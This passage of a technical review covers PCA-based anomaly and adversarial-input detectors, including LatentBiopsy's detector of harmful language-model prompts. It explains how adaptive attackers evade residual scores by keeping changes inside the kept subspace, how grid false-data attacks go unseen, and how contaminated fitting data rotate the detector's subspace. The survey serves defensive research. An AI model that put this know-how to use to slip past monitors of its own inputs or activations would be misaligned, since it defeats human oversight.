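| 0.1 along a component with variance 0.0001 | 0.07 | 3.1 |

Q detects the change along a component with variance 0.01 better than M² does, because M² also includes the random variation of 511 other components. Only M² gives a useful signal for the small change in the far tail, but it depends heavily on the smallest variances, which PCA tends to underestimate when data are limited. If a feature never varies on clean data, the formula for M² divides by zero.

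An invertible linear layer can change Q a great deal but leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the layer transforms the covariance matrix along with the point. Any advantage of computing the Mahalanobis distance on features instead of pixels must therefore come from the network's nonlinear steps or from the information it discards.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined an anomaly score that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. It worked very well even though the assumption that all classes share a covariance matrix is unrealistic. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that it worked because of directions in feature space that the classifier hardly uses.

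They tested this on a network with 512 final features, trained on CIFAR-10. The out-of-distribution inputs came from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

| Components used | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 classes | AUROC for detecting SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 88.09% |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.05% |

The AUROCs come from features with the nearest class mean subtracted, so the components used for them are not the same as those in the accuracy column. When Kamoi and Kobayashi used a single mean for all the data, components 10 to 512 still had an AUROC of 93.94%, so directions that are nearly useless for classification can detect unfamiliar images very well.

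Kamoi and Kobayashi combined scores from several layers to detect adversarial perturbations, and trained the combination on one-step attacks. Without the nine leading components, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 99.1% for an iterative attack, 94.5% for Carlini and Wagner's and 82.0% for DeepFool. On CIFAR-100, it was 70.5% for DeepFool. These results support the use of low-variance directions, but the detector was trained on attacked images, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. They did not test the unweighted Q.

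Adding ODIN, a score based on the classifier's confidence, improved the detection of out-of-distribution inputs in most cases, but it made the detector less reliable on adversarial attacks that were not in its training data. Attackers directly manipulate the classifier's confidence, so a detector that relies on it is easier to evade.

The classification result also suggests a limit on Q. Suppose the final layer computes class outputs Wh + b. To change the prediction from class y to class t, an attacker has to move the features h along wt − wy, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If nine components are enough for full accuracy, most of the required movement can lie inside a nine-dimensional P. Whatever such an attack adds to Q is then mostly a side effect, like the traces that Raina and Gales found in text embeddings.

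### GeoDetect and vision-language embeddings

*GeoDetect* looks for attacks on models that combine images with text. CLIP produces separate embeddings for an image and a caption and compares them. ALBEF and TCL also have a network that combines the two into a fused embedding. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that these models' embeddings concentrate along fewer directions than an ordinary ImageNet classifier's features, which should make them more suitable for PCA.

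Their theory makes two main assumptions. The variances of clean embeddings differ greatly between directions, and clean embeddings lie within a distance α of some manifold. They also treat clean and attacked embeddings as Gaussian. They then model an attack that moves a clean embedding z as far as possible from the clean distribution, and derive the attacked embedding

z′ = t(C + tI)⁻¹z

where t is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. This multiplies the coordinate along component i by t/(λi + t). With t = 1, a coordinate with variance 9 shrinks to 10% of its value, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 99%.

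Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that attacks suppress directions along the manifold and amplify directions perpendicular to it. The formula does not support the claim of amplification, because every factor is less than 1. If the embeddings have mean zero, the tail's share of the remaining energy rises, but Q falls slightly.

They also state that attacked embeddings more than 3α from the manifold will be further, on average, from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding would be. Distance from the manifold is not enough to guarantee this. For example, if clean points form a circle of radius R, the centre is R from every point, while two random points on the circle are 1.27R apart on average.

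Their measurements are more convincing than the theory. Besides the longer residuals mentioned earlier, attacked CLIP embeddings had more energy than clean ones in the directions with the least clean variation. But the clean and attacked distributions differed most along the leading 20 or so components, so a score based only on the residual would ignore part of the signal. The detector itself does not use the residual. It uses one of four other scores:

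- the average distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings
- the Mahalanobis distance
- kernel density, which is high where clean embeddings are close together
- local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance

The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate for a point is −1 divided by the average of log(rj/rmax), where r1, …, rm are the distances to its nearest neighbours and rmax is the largest of them. If the points spread evenly in p dimensions, the estimate is close to p. The LID detector feeds the estimates from several layers to a classifier trained on clean and attacked examples.

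The table gives AUROCs on ImageNet for attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. MCM is an out-of-distribution score based on how well an image matches the class descriptions.

| Score | CLIP, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on fused embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.7% | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6% | 99.9% | 81.4% |
| Kernel density | 98.7% | 96.8% | 66.8% |
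| LID | 99.3% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| MCM | 86.1% | 92.2% | 63.0% |

The nearest-neighbour score uses only the output of the image encoder. It was almost perfect at detecting attacks on that output but close to chance on attacks on the fused embedding. A defender who monitors one layer can therefore miss an attack aimed at another.

MCM is a good out-of-distribution score, but it was less consistent at detecting adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 41% for the image-embedding attack on CLIP and 34% for the fused-embedding attack on ALBEF, so it usually scored attacked images as more in-distribution than clean ones.

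The high figures also depend on the attack. The attacks that produced them target the embeddings that the detector examines, so large shifts in those embeddings are unsurprising. *GeoDetect*'s kernel-density score had an AUROC of 99% or more on CIFAR-10. But when Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that altered a CIFAR-10 classifier's prediction, the attacked image had a higher kernel density than its original 80% of the time.

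Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who knew the model and the detector and tried to shift the embedding while keeping the detector's score low. The attackers used different clean reference images than the detector did, so they could not exploit its exact set of neighbours. The next table shows AUROCs for attacks on the image embedding when the model matched Flickr30k photographs with captions.

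| Model | Nearest neighbours, unaware attacker | Nearest neighbours, adaptive attacker | LID, unaware attacker | LID, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | 100% | 68% | 98% | 84% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 100% | 61% | 99% | 32% |
| ALBEF | 100% | 51% | 95% | 72% |
| TCL | 96% | 51% | 91% | 77% |

On COCO, another captioned-photo collection, the figures under adaptive attack were higher, at 68–74% for nearest neighbours and 84–93% for LID. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe *GeoDetect* as robust in this setting, which is fair for LID on COCO, but the nearest-neighbour score lost most of its usefulness on both collections.

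### CREWA and out-of-distribution inputs

Plain PCA on features has a mixed record at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work that found it insufficient, so they used kernel PCA instead. Other researchers have combined the part of the features that PCA discards with the classifier's output. *Revisit PCA based Technique for Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) describes one such method, which converts the discarded part into an output for an extra class. Softmax then compares this output with those of the real classes.

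Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy*, measure the residual around class means instead of a single overall mean. Their method, CREWA, uses one PCA model of the variation within classes. For a class c with mean μc, the centred residual and its energy are

rc = (h − μc) − VVᵀ(h − μc) and Qc = ‖rc‖²

Centring each class separately can reveal points that ordinary PCA misses in the space between clusters. Suppose two classes have means at (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With k = 1, ordinary PCA keeps the first axis and gives the midpoint Q = 0, but PCA on the variation within classes keeps the second axis. The midpoint then has Qc = 25 from either mean, compared with an average of 0.01 for clean points.

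In this example, the same score would detect an adversarial perturbation that left the features near the midpoint, but not one that moved them to the centre of the wrong class.

CREWA adds a second score that measures how well the centred residual agrees with the classifier's weight vector for the selected class. Gul and colleagues intend it to help detect out-of-distribution inputs that a residual score would miss because much of their energy is in the leading components. They report consistent improvements over strong baselines on convolutional networks and transformers. Those improvements are for out-of-distribution inputs, so they are not evidence that CREWA detects adversarial perturbations.

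PCA may discard directions that affect the classifier's output and keep directions that don't. *Activation Subspaces for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the final layer's weight matrix, rather than the data's covariance, to separate feature directions that strongly affect the class outputs from those that hardly do. For example, if image brightness varied a lot on clean data but had no effect on the prediction, PCA would keep it, while this method would class it as insignificant.

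The insignificant directions distinguished inputs far from the training distribution better than the full features did. They are less promising for detecting adversarial perturbations, because an attack has to change the class outputs and so must use directions that affect them.

How well PCA residual scores work also depends on the type of network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* found that kernel PCA's reconstruction error remained competitive on vision transformers when inputs differed strongly from the training data, but other geometric scores did better on convolutional networks.

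### LatentBiopsy and harmful prompts

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) presents LatentBiopsy, a method for detecting harmful prompts from a language model's internal features. It uses the model's residual stream (unrelated to PCA residuals), a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. The method takes this list, h, at the last token of the prompt and works in four steps.

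1. Collect h at one layer for 200 safe prompts.
2. Find the first principal component v of these activations.
3. For any prompt, compute the angle θ = arccos(vᵀh / ‖h‖).
4. Fit a Gaussian to the angles of the safe prompts, and give a new prompt a high score if its angle is unlikely in either direction.

If PCA kept one component and did not subtract the mean, the squared residual Q would be ‖h‖² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between h and that component. The angle is therefore related to Q, but it does not depend on the length of h, and it distinguishes θ from 180° − θ, which have the same sine.

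Llorente-Saguer tested two small model families from Qwen, each in three versions: base, instruction-tuned, and with the tendency to refuse removed. The AUROC was between 93.7% and 96.4% for distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and 100% for distinguishing them from harmless prompts with aggressive wording. Removing the tendency to refuse made almost no difference, so the signal does not depend on the model's ability to refuse.

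The next table shows the average angles for the two base models. The last two columns give the share of the squared length of h that lies outside the first component at those angles.

| Model | Angle, ordinary | Angle, harmful | Share outside, ordinary | Share outside, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 67° | 104° | 84% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 104° | 78° | 94% | 95% |

For Qwen2.5, the share outside P is nearly the same for both kinds of prompt. The angle separates them because their average coordinates along the first component have opposite signs. Q does not measure this difference because it lies inside P. In a version with two reference directions, detection was best when Llorente-Saguer kept only the ten leading dimensions, and adding more made it worse. By contrast, Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that components after the ninth were more useful for SVHN images.

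The reversal between the two families, which Llorente-Saguer treats as an unexplained difference in how they represent harmful prompts, may simply result from the arbitrary sign of a principal component. Reversing the sign changes every angle θ to 180° − θ, which would make the Qwen3.5 angles 113° and 76°, close to those for Qwen2.5. The detector's two-sided score would stay the same.

The harmful prompts' angles varied little, with a standard deviation of about 2° in the base models, compared with 11° to 16° for ordinary prompts. The harmful prompts all came from one collection, AdvBench, and Llorente-Saguer thinks their angles are similar most likely because they follow a narrow sentence template. The detector may therefore be responding to a style of request as much as to its harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer using the evaluation data, although results varied little between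 layers. The study did not test prompts written to evade the score.

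## Changes the residual cannot see, and contaminated fitting data

LatentBiopsy separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones by their position along the first principal component, which Q ignores. An adaptive attacker can confine a perturbation δ to such directions. If δ lies in P, its off-subspace part δ⊥ is zero, and so are both terms that δ adds to Q. Then Q(x + δ) = Q(x), however large δ is, and moving the control limit can't separate the attacked point from the clean one.

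### Zero residual far from all nominal data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that a point can be arbitrarily far from every nominal point and still have zero residual.

1. A point in P equals its own projection, so its residual is zero.
2. Start from the projection of a nominal point on the outer edge of the projected data, and move outward within P. The moving point a never leaves P, so its residual stays at zero.
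3. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from a nominal point x to a is Q(x) plus the squared distance within P from the projection of x to a. The second part grows without limit for every nominal point as a moves outward.

The point a therefore ranks as no more anomalous than the most ordinary nominal point. A linear autoencoder has the same weakness because, at its best fit, it learns the same subspace as PCA. Switching to a nonlinear one doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Bouman and Heskes found that small nonlinear autoencoders can reconstruct points far from the data almost perfectly.

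Image pixel values are bounded, which limits how far a distant point can lie from the rest of the data. The proof therefore matters more for measurements with no fixed upper limit, such as traffic volumes. It also applies to distant points, whereas most adversarial perturbations are small and need a different remedy.

### Measuring distance inside the subspace

Engineers usually pair Q with Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling. It measures how far a point lies from the mean within P, relative to the normal spread in each direction:

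T² = c1²/λ1 + … + ck²/λk

where ci is the centred point's coordinate along component i. This is the part of the Mahalanobis distance that comes from the kept components. For Gaussian data with known variances, T² follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, so it has mean k and standard deviation √(2k). The distant points in the proof have an enormous T², and a defender who monitors both statistics would catch them.

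The results differ for small moves inside P. The table uses the earlier 100-dimensional example, with 20 kept components of variance 1 and 80 tail components of variance 0.01. It shows the share of points flagged by each statistic when each is separately set to a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Shift along one kept component | Flagged by Q | Flagged by T² |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 1% |
| 1 (one standard deviation) | 1% | 1.6% |
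| 3 | 1% | 16% |
| 6 | 1% | 92% |

Undirected noise of norm 1, by comparison, set off the Q alarm 99% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, T² would be even less sensitive to an ordinary attack. Under the Gaussian model, T² has a standard deviation of about 21 when it uses the 216 components that hold 95% of the variance. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, as assumed earlier, the first 98 components have an average variance of about 1.8. An attack with a budget of 8/255 has an energy of at most 3. Putting all of that energy into a component of average variance would raise T² by about 1.7 on average, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

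T² also misses unusual points that lie near the center of the data. For example, the empty midpoint between two equal clusters has T² = 0 as well as Q = 0. Bouman and Heskes warn more generally that distances and densities in an autoencoder's compressed representation do not always reveal anomalies, because an anomaly can lie close to normal data there.

### Whether harmful changes exist inside the subspace

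The gap in coverage matters because changes inside P can fool a model, as Carlini and Wagner found. Their perturbations changed only the leading components and still produced the wrong class. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector did not flag them because it uses only the last components. Q would not have changed either, provided the defender's P contained the components that the attack used.

The main defense of the residual score is that an attacker who keeps the change within the leading components, where the residual cannot detect it, has to make a larger change. Carlini and Wagner measured this on MNIST with 26 small fully connected networks, each given between 9 and 784 leading components of the image. Fooling the 25-component network took a change nearly three times as large, on average, as fooling the one given all 784. However, an unprotected convolutional network was both more accurate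 and harder to fool than the 25-component network.

They then kept the architecture fixed. They projected the digits onto the leading components, turned the result back into images and trained a convolutional network on them. This network was no harder to fool than one trained on the original digits. The difference between the architectures may reflect the leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, which make fully connected networks sensitive outside P. If so, removing the directions outside P would help a fully connected network more than a convolutional one.

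Projecting inputs onto P before classification also makes Q less useful for detecting attacks. Since δ⊥ can't affect such a classifier, the smallest adversarial perturbation in L2 norm tends to lie inside P and leave Q unchanged, even if the attacker doesn't know about Q.

An attacker who faces an ordinary network, trained on unprojected images, probably does pay for confinement. For a roughly linear network whose gradient spreads evenly over all dimensions, the confined attack must be √(d/k) times as long as an unrestricted one:

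| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Components at 95% retained variance | 153 of 784 | 216 of 3,072 |
| Estimated cost of confinement | 2.3 times | 3.8 times |
| Average norm of Carlini and Wagner's unrestricted attack | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Estimated norm when confined to P | 4.6 | 0.64 |

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice a change at a norm of about 3.8, so confinement might make the attack visible. On CIFAR-10, confinement increases the norm proportionally more, but this helps the defender very little, because a norm of 0.64 is a typical change of about 3/255 per pixel value, well within the usual perturbation budget. Mouton's restricted attacks on CIFAR-10 were easy to see, but they could use only a few leading components instead of 216.

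In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for harmful changes on the data manifold. They built a dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated, so that they knew the manifold exactly. For ordinary attacks, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attacks left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold.

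Stutz and colleagues then restricted the search to images on the manifold, using learned approximations of it for handwritten characters, clothing and faces. They still found adversarial examples, but these were significantly harder to find and usually changed the image more. The changes were meaningful, such as the removal of an 8's tail or a pullover's collar. Stutz and colleagues argue that these examples are simply generalisation errors, meaning plausible new images that the network gets wrong. Training on them improved accuracy on ordinary test images.

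An on-manifold adversarial example may not lie exactly in P, because the manifold is curved and P is flat. But its Q and T² should both be typical of clean data, so a detector of unusual inputs should not be expected to flag it. Reducing misclassifications of such examples requires a better classifier.

Recent adaptive attacks, such as those in *GeoDetect*, have tested other geometric scores more directly than Q. In those attacks, the attacker had to balance damage against a lower score. An attacker who knows P has a simpler problem with Q, because a perturbation that stays in P cannot change the score. The only open question is how much damage such a perturbation can do.

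### False data in a power grid

In electricity grids, a change inside the subspace is certain to cause damage, because operators act on the projection itself. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from many measurements of power flows and voltages. There are more measurements than unknowns, so the readings have to agree with one another, and a large residual suggests a faulty meter.

At a junction where power arrives on line a and leaves on lines b and c, consistent readings satisfy a = b + c. This equation defines a plane, and the squared distance from it is Q = (a − b − c)²/3. If the true readings are 10, 6 and 4, replacing the first with a false value of 12 raises Q from 0 to 1.33. Changing the readings to 12, 8 and 4 leaves Q at 0, but the operator now believes that line b carries 8 units instead of 6.

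Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, give the general form. The measurements are z = h(x) + e, where x is the state, h follows from the physics of the grid and e is meter noise. Near an operating point, a change δ in the state changes the measurements by Hδ, where H is the table of derivatives of h. The residual is then approximately

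r = S(z − h(x0)), with SH = 0

where x0 is the operating point and S removes whatever a change of state could explain. The columns of H span a subspace that plays the role of P, although it comes from a physical model instead of PCA. False data of the form Hc shift the estimated state by c and leave r unchanged. This is exact for a linear model and holds to first order for a real alternating-current grid.

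Such an attack requires the grid's layout and line parameters, which may be hard to obtain. It can also push the readings outside their normal range, where other detectors may flag them. Newer attacks avoid both problems by training a neural network on past measurements and replacing the real readings with its output.

### Residuals that are too small

Liu and colleagues tested three generated attacks on two simulated grids, one with 14 nodes and one with 118. The standard alarm uses J, the sum of squared residuals after dividing each by its meter's noise level, and flags only high values. It caught between 1% and 5% of the attacks, no better than its false-alarm rate of about 4.5% on normal readings. But J was far below normal in every case:

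| Grid | Attack | Median J, normal | Median J, attacked | Caught by upper limit | Caught by two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | Measurement completion | 40.2 | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| 14 nodes | Autoencoder | 40.2 | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| 14 nodes | Adversarially trained generator | 40.2 | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
| 118 nodes | Measurement completion | 354.7 | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
| 118 nodes | Autoencoder | 354.7 | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
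| 118 nodes | Adversarially trained generator | 354.7 | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

The two-sided test raises an alarm when J falls outside the middle 95% of its values on held-out normal data. Its false-alarm rate was about 4%.

The residuals shrink because training with squared error pushes the generators to output the average of everything that fits their input. The pattern of power flows is predictable, so the generators reproduce it. Meter noise is mostly unpredictable and averages out to nearly zero, which makes generated readings more consistent with one another than real ones are.

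An upper limit on J fails to detect attacks that shrink the residual. On the smaller grid, J for normal readings approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 68 − 27 = 41 degrees of freedom, and the 5% limit is 56.9. If an attack cuts all residual energy to a quarter, J exceeds that limit only when a chi-square variable with 41 degrees of freedom exceeds 228, which practically never happens. A two-sided test also has a lower limit of about 25, and J falls below it whenever the same variable is under 100, which is almost always. The real attacks reduced the energy less uniformly, so the two-sided test missed up to 11% of them.

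The two-sided test catches an attacker who cancels the clean residual and brings Q down to zero, but it detects less undirected noise. In the 100-dimensional example, a one-sided 1% limit on Q is 1.123. Splitting the 1% between the tails gives limits of 0.512 and 1.163, and the share of undirected noise of norm 0.5 that the detector catches falls from about 21% to 15%. The defender should set both limits on held-out data. In the earlier mixture of smooth and textured images, the average smooth image has Q = 0.4, so a lower limit of 0.512 would flag it even without an attack.

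Non-Gaussian noise weakened the test. When Liu and colleagues made the meter noise heavy-tailed, uniform or correlated, the test caught between 70% and 88% of autoencoder attacks on the smaller grid. Standard outlier detectors applied to the whole residual vector caught at most 6% under the original noise, because they flag points far from the normal ones and these residuals cluster near zero.

A test for small residuals also detects only false data that lack realistic noise. If an attacker adds consistent false data to real readings, the real meter noise remains and J stays normal. The study excludes attackers who adapt to the test, and it leaves attackers who restore normal residual statistics for future work.

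### How contaminated data rotate the subspace

The attacks so far take the defender's fitted P as given, but an attacker who can influence the nominal data can also change P. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few extreme points can determine which directions PCA keeps.

Suppose that in the 100-dimensional example a fraction f of the fitting points have moved by a distance s along one tail direction, half of them each way. The variance along that direction rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + fs². Once this exceeds 1, the direction replaces one of the 20 leading components. With 10% of the points, s = 3.15 is enough, and with 1%, s = 10. If the defender still keeps 20 components, changes along the new direction then have almost no effect on Q.

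Contamination can also distort the control limit. If the limit is the tenth largest of 999 held-out scores, ten contaminated points with residuals longer than all the others raise it to the smallest of their ten scores.

Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, work out the largest possible rotation when an attacker can modify the entire data matrix. They limit the total change to η, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all entries. They measure rotation by the largest principal angle, which reaches 90° when some direction in the new subspace is perpendicular to the whole of the old one. The attacker can achieve 90° if

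η ≥ (σk − σk+1)/√2

where σi is the i-th singular value of the centred data. The reason is that PCA switches directions when the two singular values meet, and the cheapest way to make them meet is to lower one and raise the other by half the gap each. If the modification must have rank one, as when the attacker changes a single data point, the threshold is the full gap, σk − σk+1.

In the example, the standard deviations on either side of the cutoff are 1 and 0.1. The threshold is a typical change of 0.64 per point, about 14% of the typical length of a clean point. If the defender kept 18 components instead, the gap would be zero and the slightest change could rotate P by 90°. A clear gap in the spectrum therefore protects against contamination and also improves detection.

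The angle can exaggerate the harm, though. Even at 90°, the other k − 1 directions may not have moved, and the direction that enters P may be useless to the attacker. Li and colleagues demonstrate practical damage in a regression rather than a detector. They used four principal components to predict the octane rating of gasoline, with data from 60 samples measured at 401 wavelengths. The fit worsened as the budget grew, then collapsed at the predicted threshold.

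### ANTIDOTE and its remedy

The clearest evidence about detectors comes from internet traffic. Lakhina and colleagues' method refits PCA regularly, so anyone who can add traffic to the network can influence the next model. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) simulated this on data from the Abilene network. The attacker added varying amounts of junk traffic along one route for a week, then flooded the same route with traffic in a denial-of-service attack.

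With clean fitting data, the detector missed 4% of floods. It missed 24% when junk traffic in the fitting data raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports a sevenfold increase in the miss rate from the same amount of extra traffic. Keeping more components did not help, presumably because a larger P can more easily include the contaminated direction.

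In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein and colleagues varied what the attacker knew. An attacker who knew all traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with 10% more traffic and eventually to over 90%. They consider such knowledge unrealistic and use this attacker to find the limits of the threat.

Gradual contamination needed less extra traffic. Before fitting each new model, the defender removes anything the current model flags, but a model fitted to slightly contaminated data lets slightly more contamination through. In the 2008 experiments, growth of 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks. *ANTIDOTE* tests gradual contamination on synthetic traffic with stable weekly patterns, because PCA did not work consistently from week to week on the real six-month record.

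The remedy replaces variance with a measure of spread that extreme points can barely affect. For a list of coordinates r along some direction, the median absolute deviation is

MAD = 1.486 × median of |r − median(r)|

The constant makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) equal to the standard deviation for Gaussian data. In the example with 10% contaminated points, the standard deviation along the tail direction rises from 0.1 to 1, but the MAD rises only to 0.11, so the direction stays in the tail. *ANTIDOTE* uses the existing PCA-GRID algorithm to search for the directions with the largest MAD, and centres the data on a multidimensional median instead of the mean.

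*ANTIDOTE* also fits its Laplace-based alarm limit with the median and MAD of the squared residuals. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) shows that both this limit and the usual Jackson–Mudholkar limit were reasonable for ordinary PCA, but that the Jackson–Mudholkar limit would have flagged far too much normal traffic with the PCA-GRID subspace that *ANTIDOTE* uses.

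Ordinary PCA and *ANTIDOTE* performed about equally well on clean data. With 10% junk traffic, ordinary PCA became much worse and *ANTIDOTE* only slightly worse. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also reports far fewer false alarms from the robust detector under contamination. The robust subspace helped even without contamination. Nelson found that ordinary PCA left unusually small residuals for traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles, so a flood on that route could go undetected. PCA-GRID left larger residuals on nearly every route.

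These tests used contamination designed to inflate variance, which ordinary PCA responds to. An attacker who knew the defender used the MAD might do better, especially if they controlled a large share of the data, because the MAD gives no protection once half the points are contaminated.

Robust fitting can also discard normal variation that is rare. A word that occurs in 1% of documents has a median absolute deviation of zero, the same as a word that never occurs. The method therefore suits traffic volumes, which vary constantly, much better than sparse data, where a rare but normal value can look like contamination.
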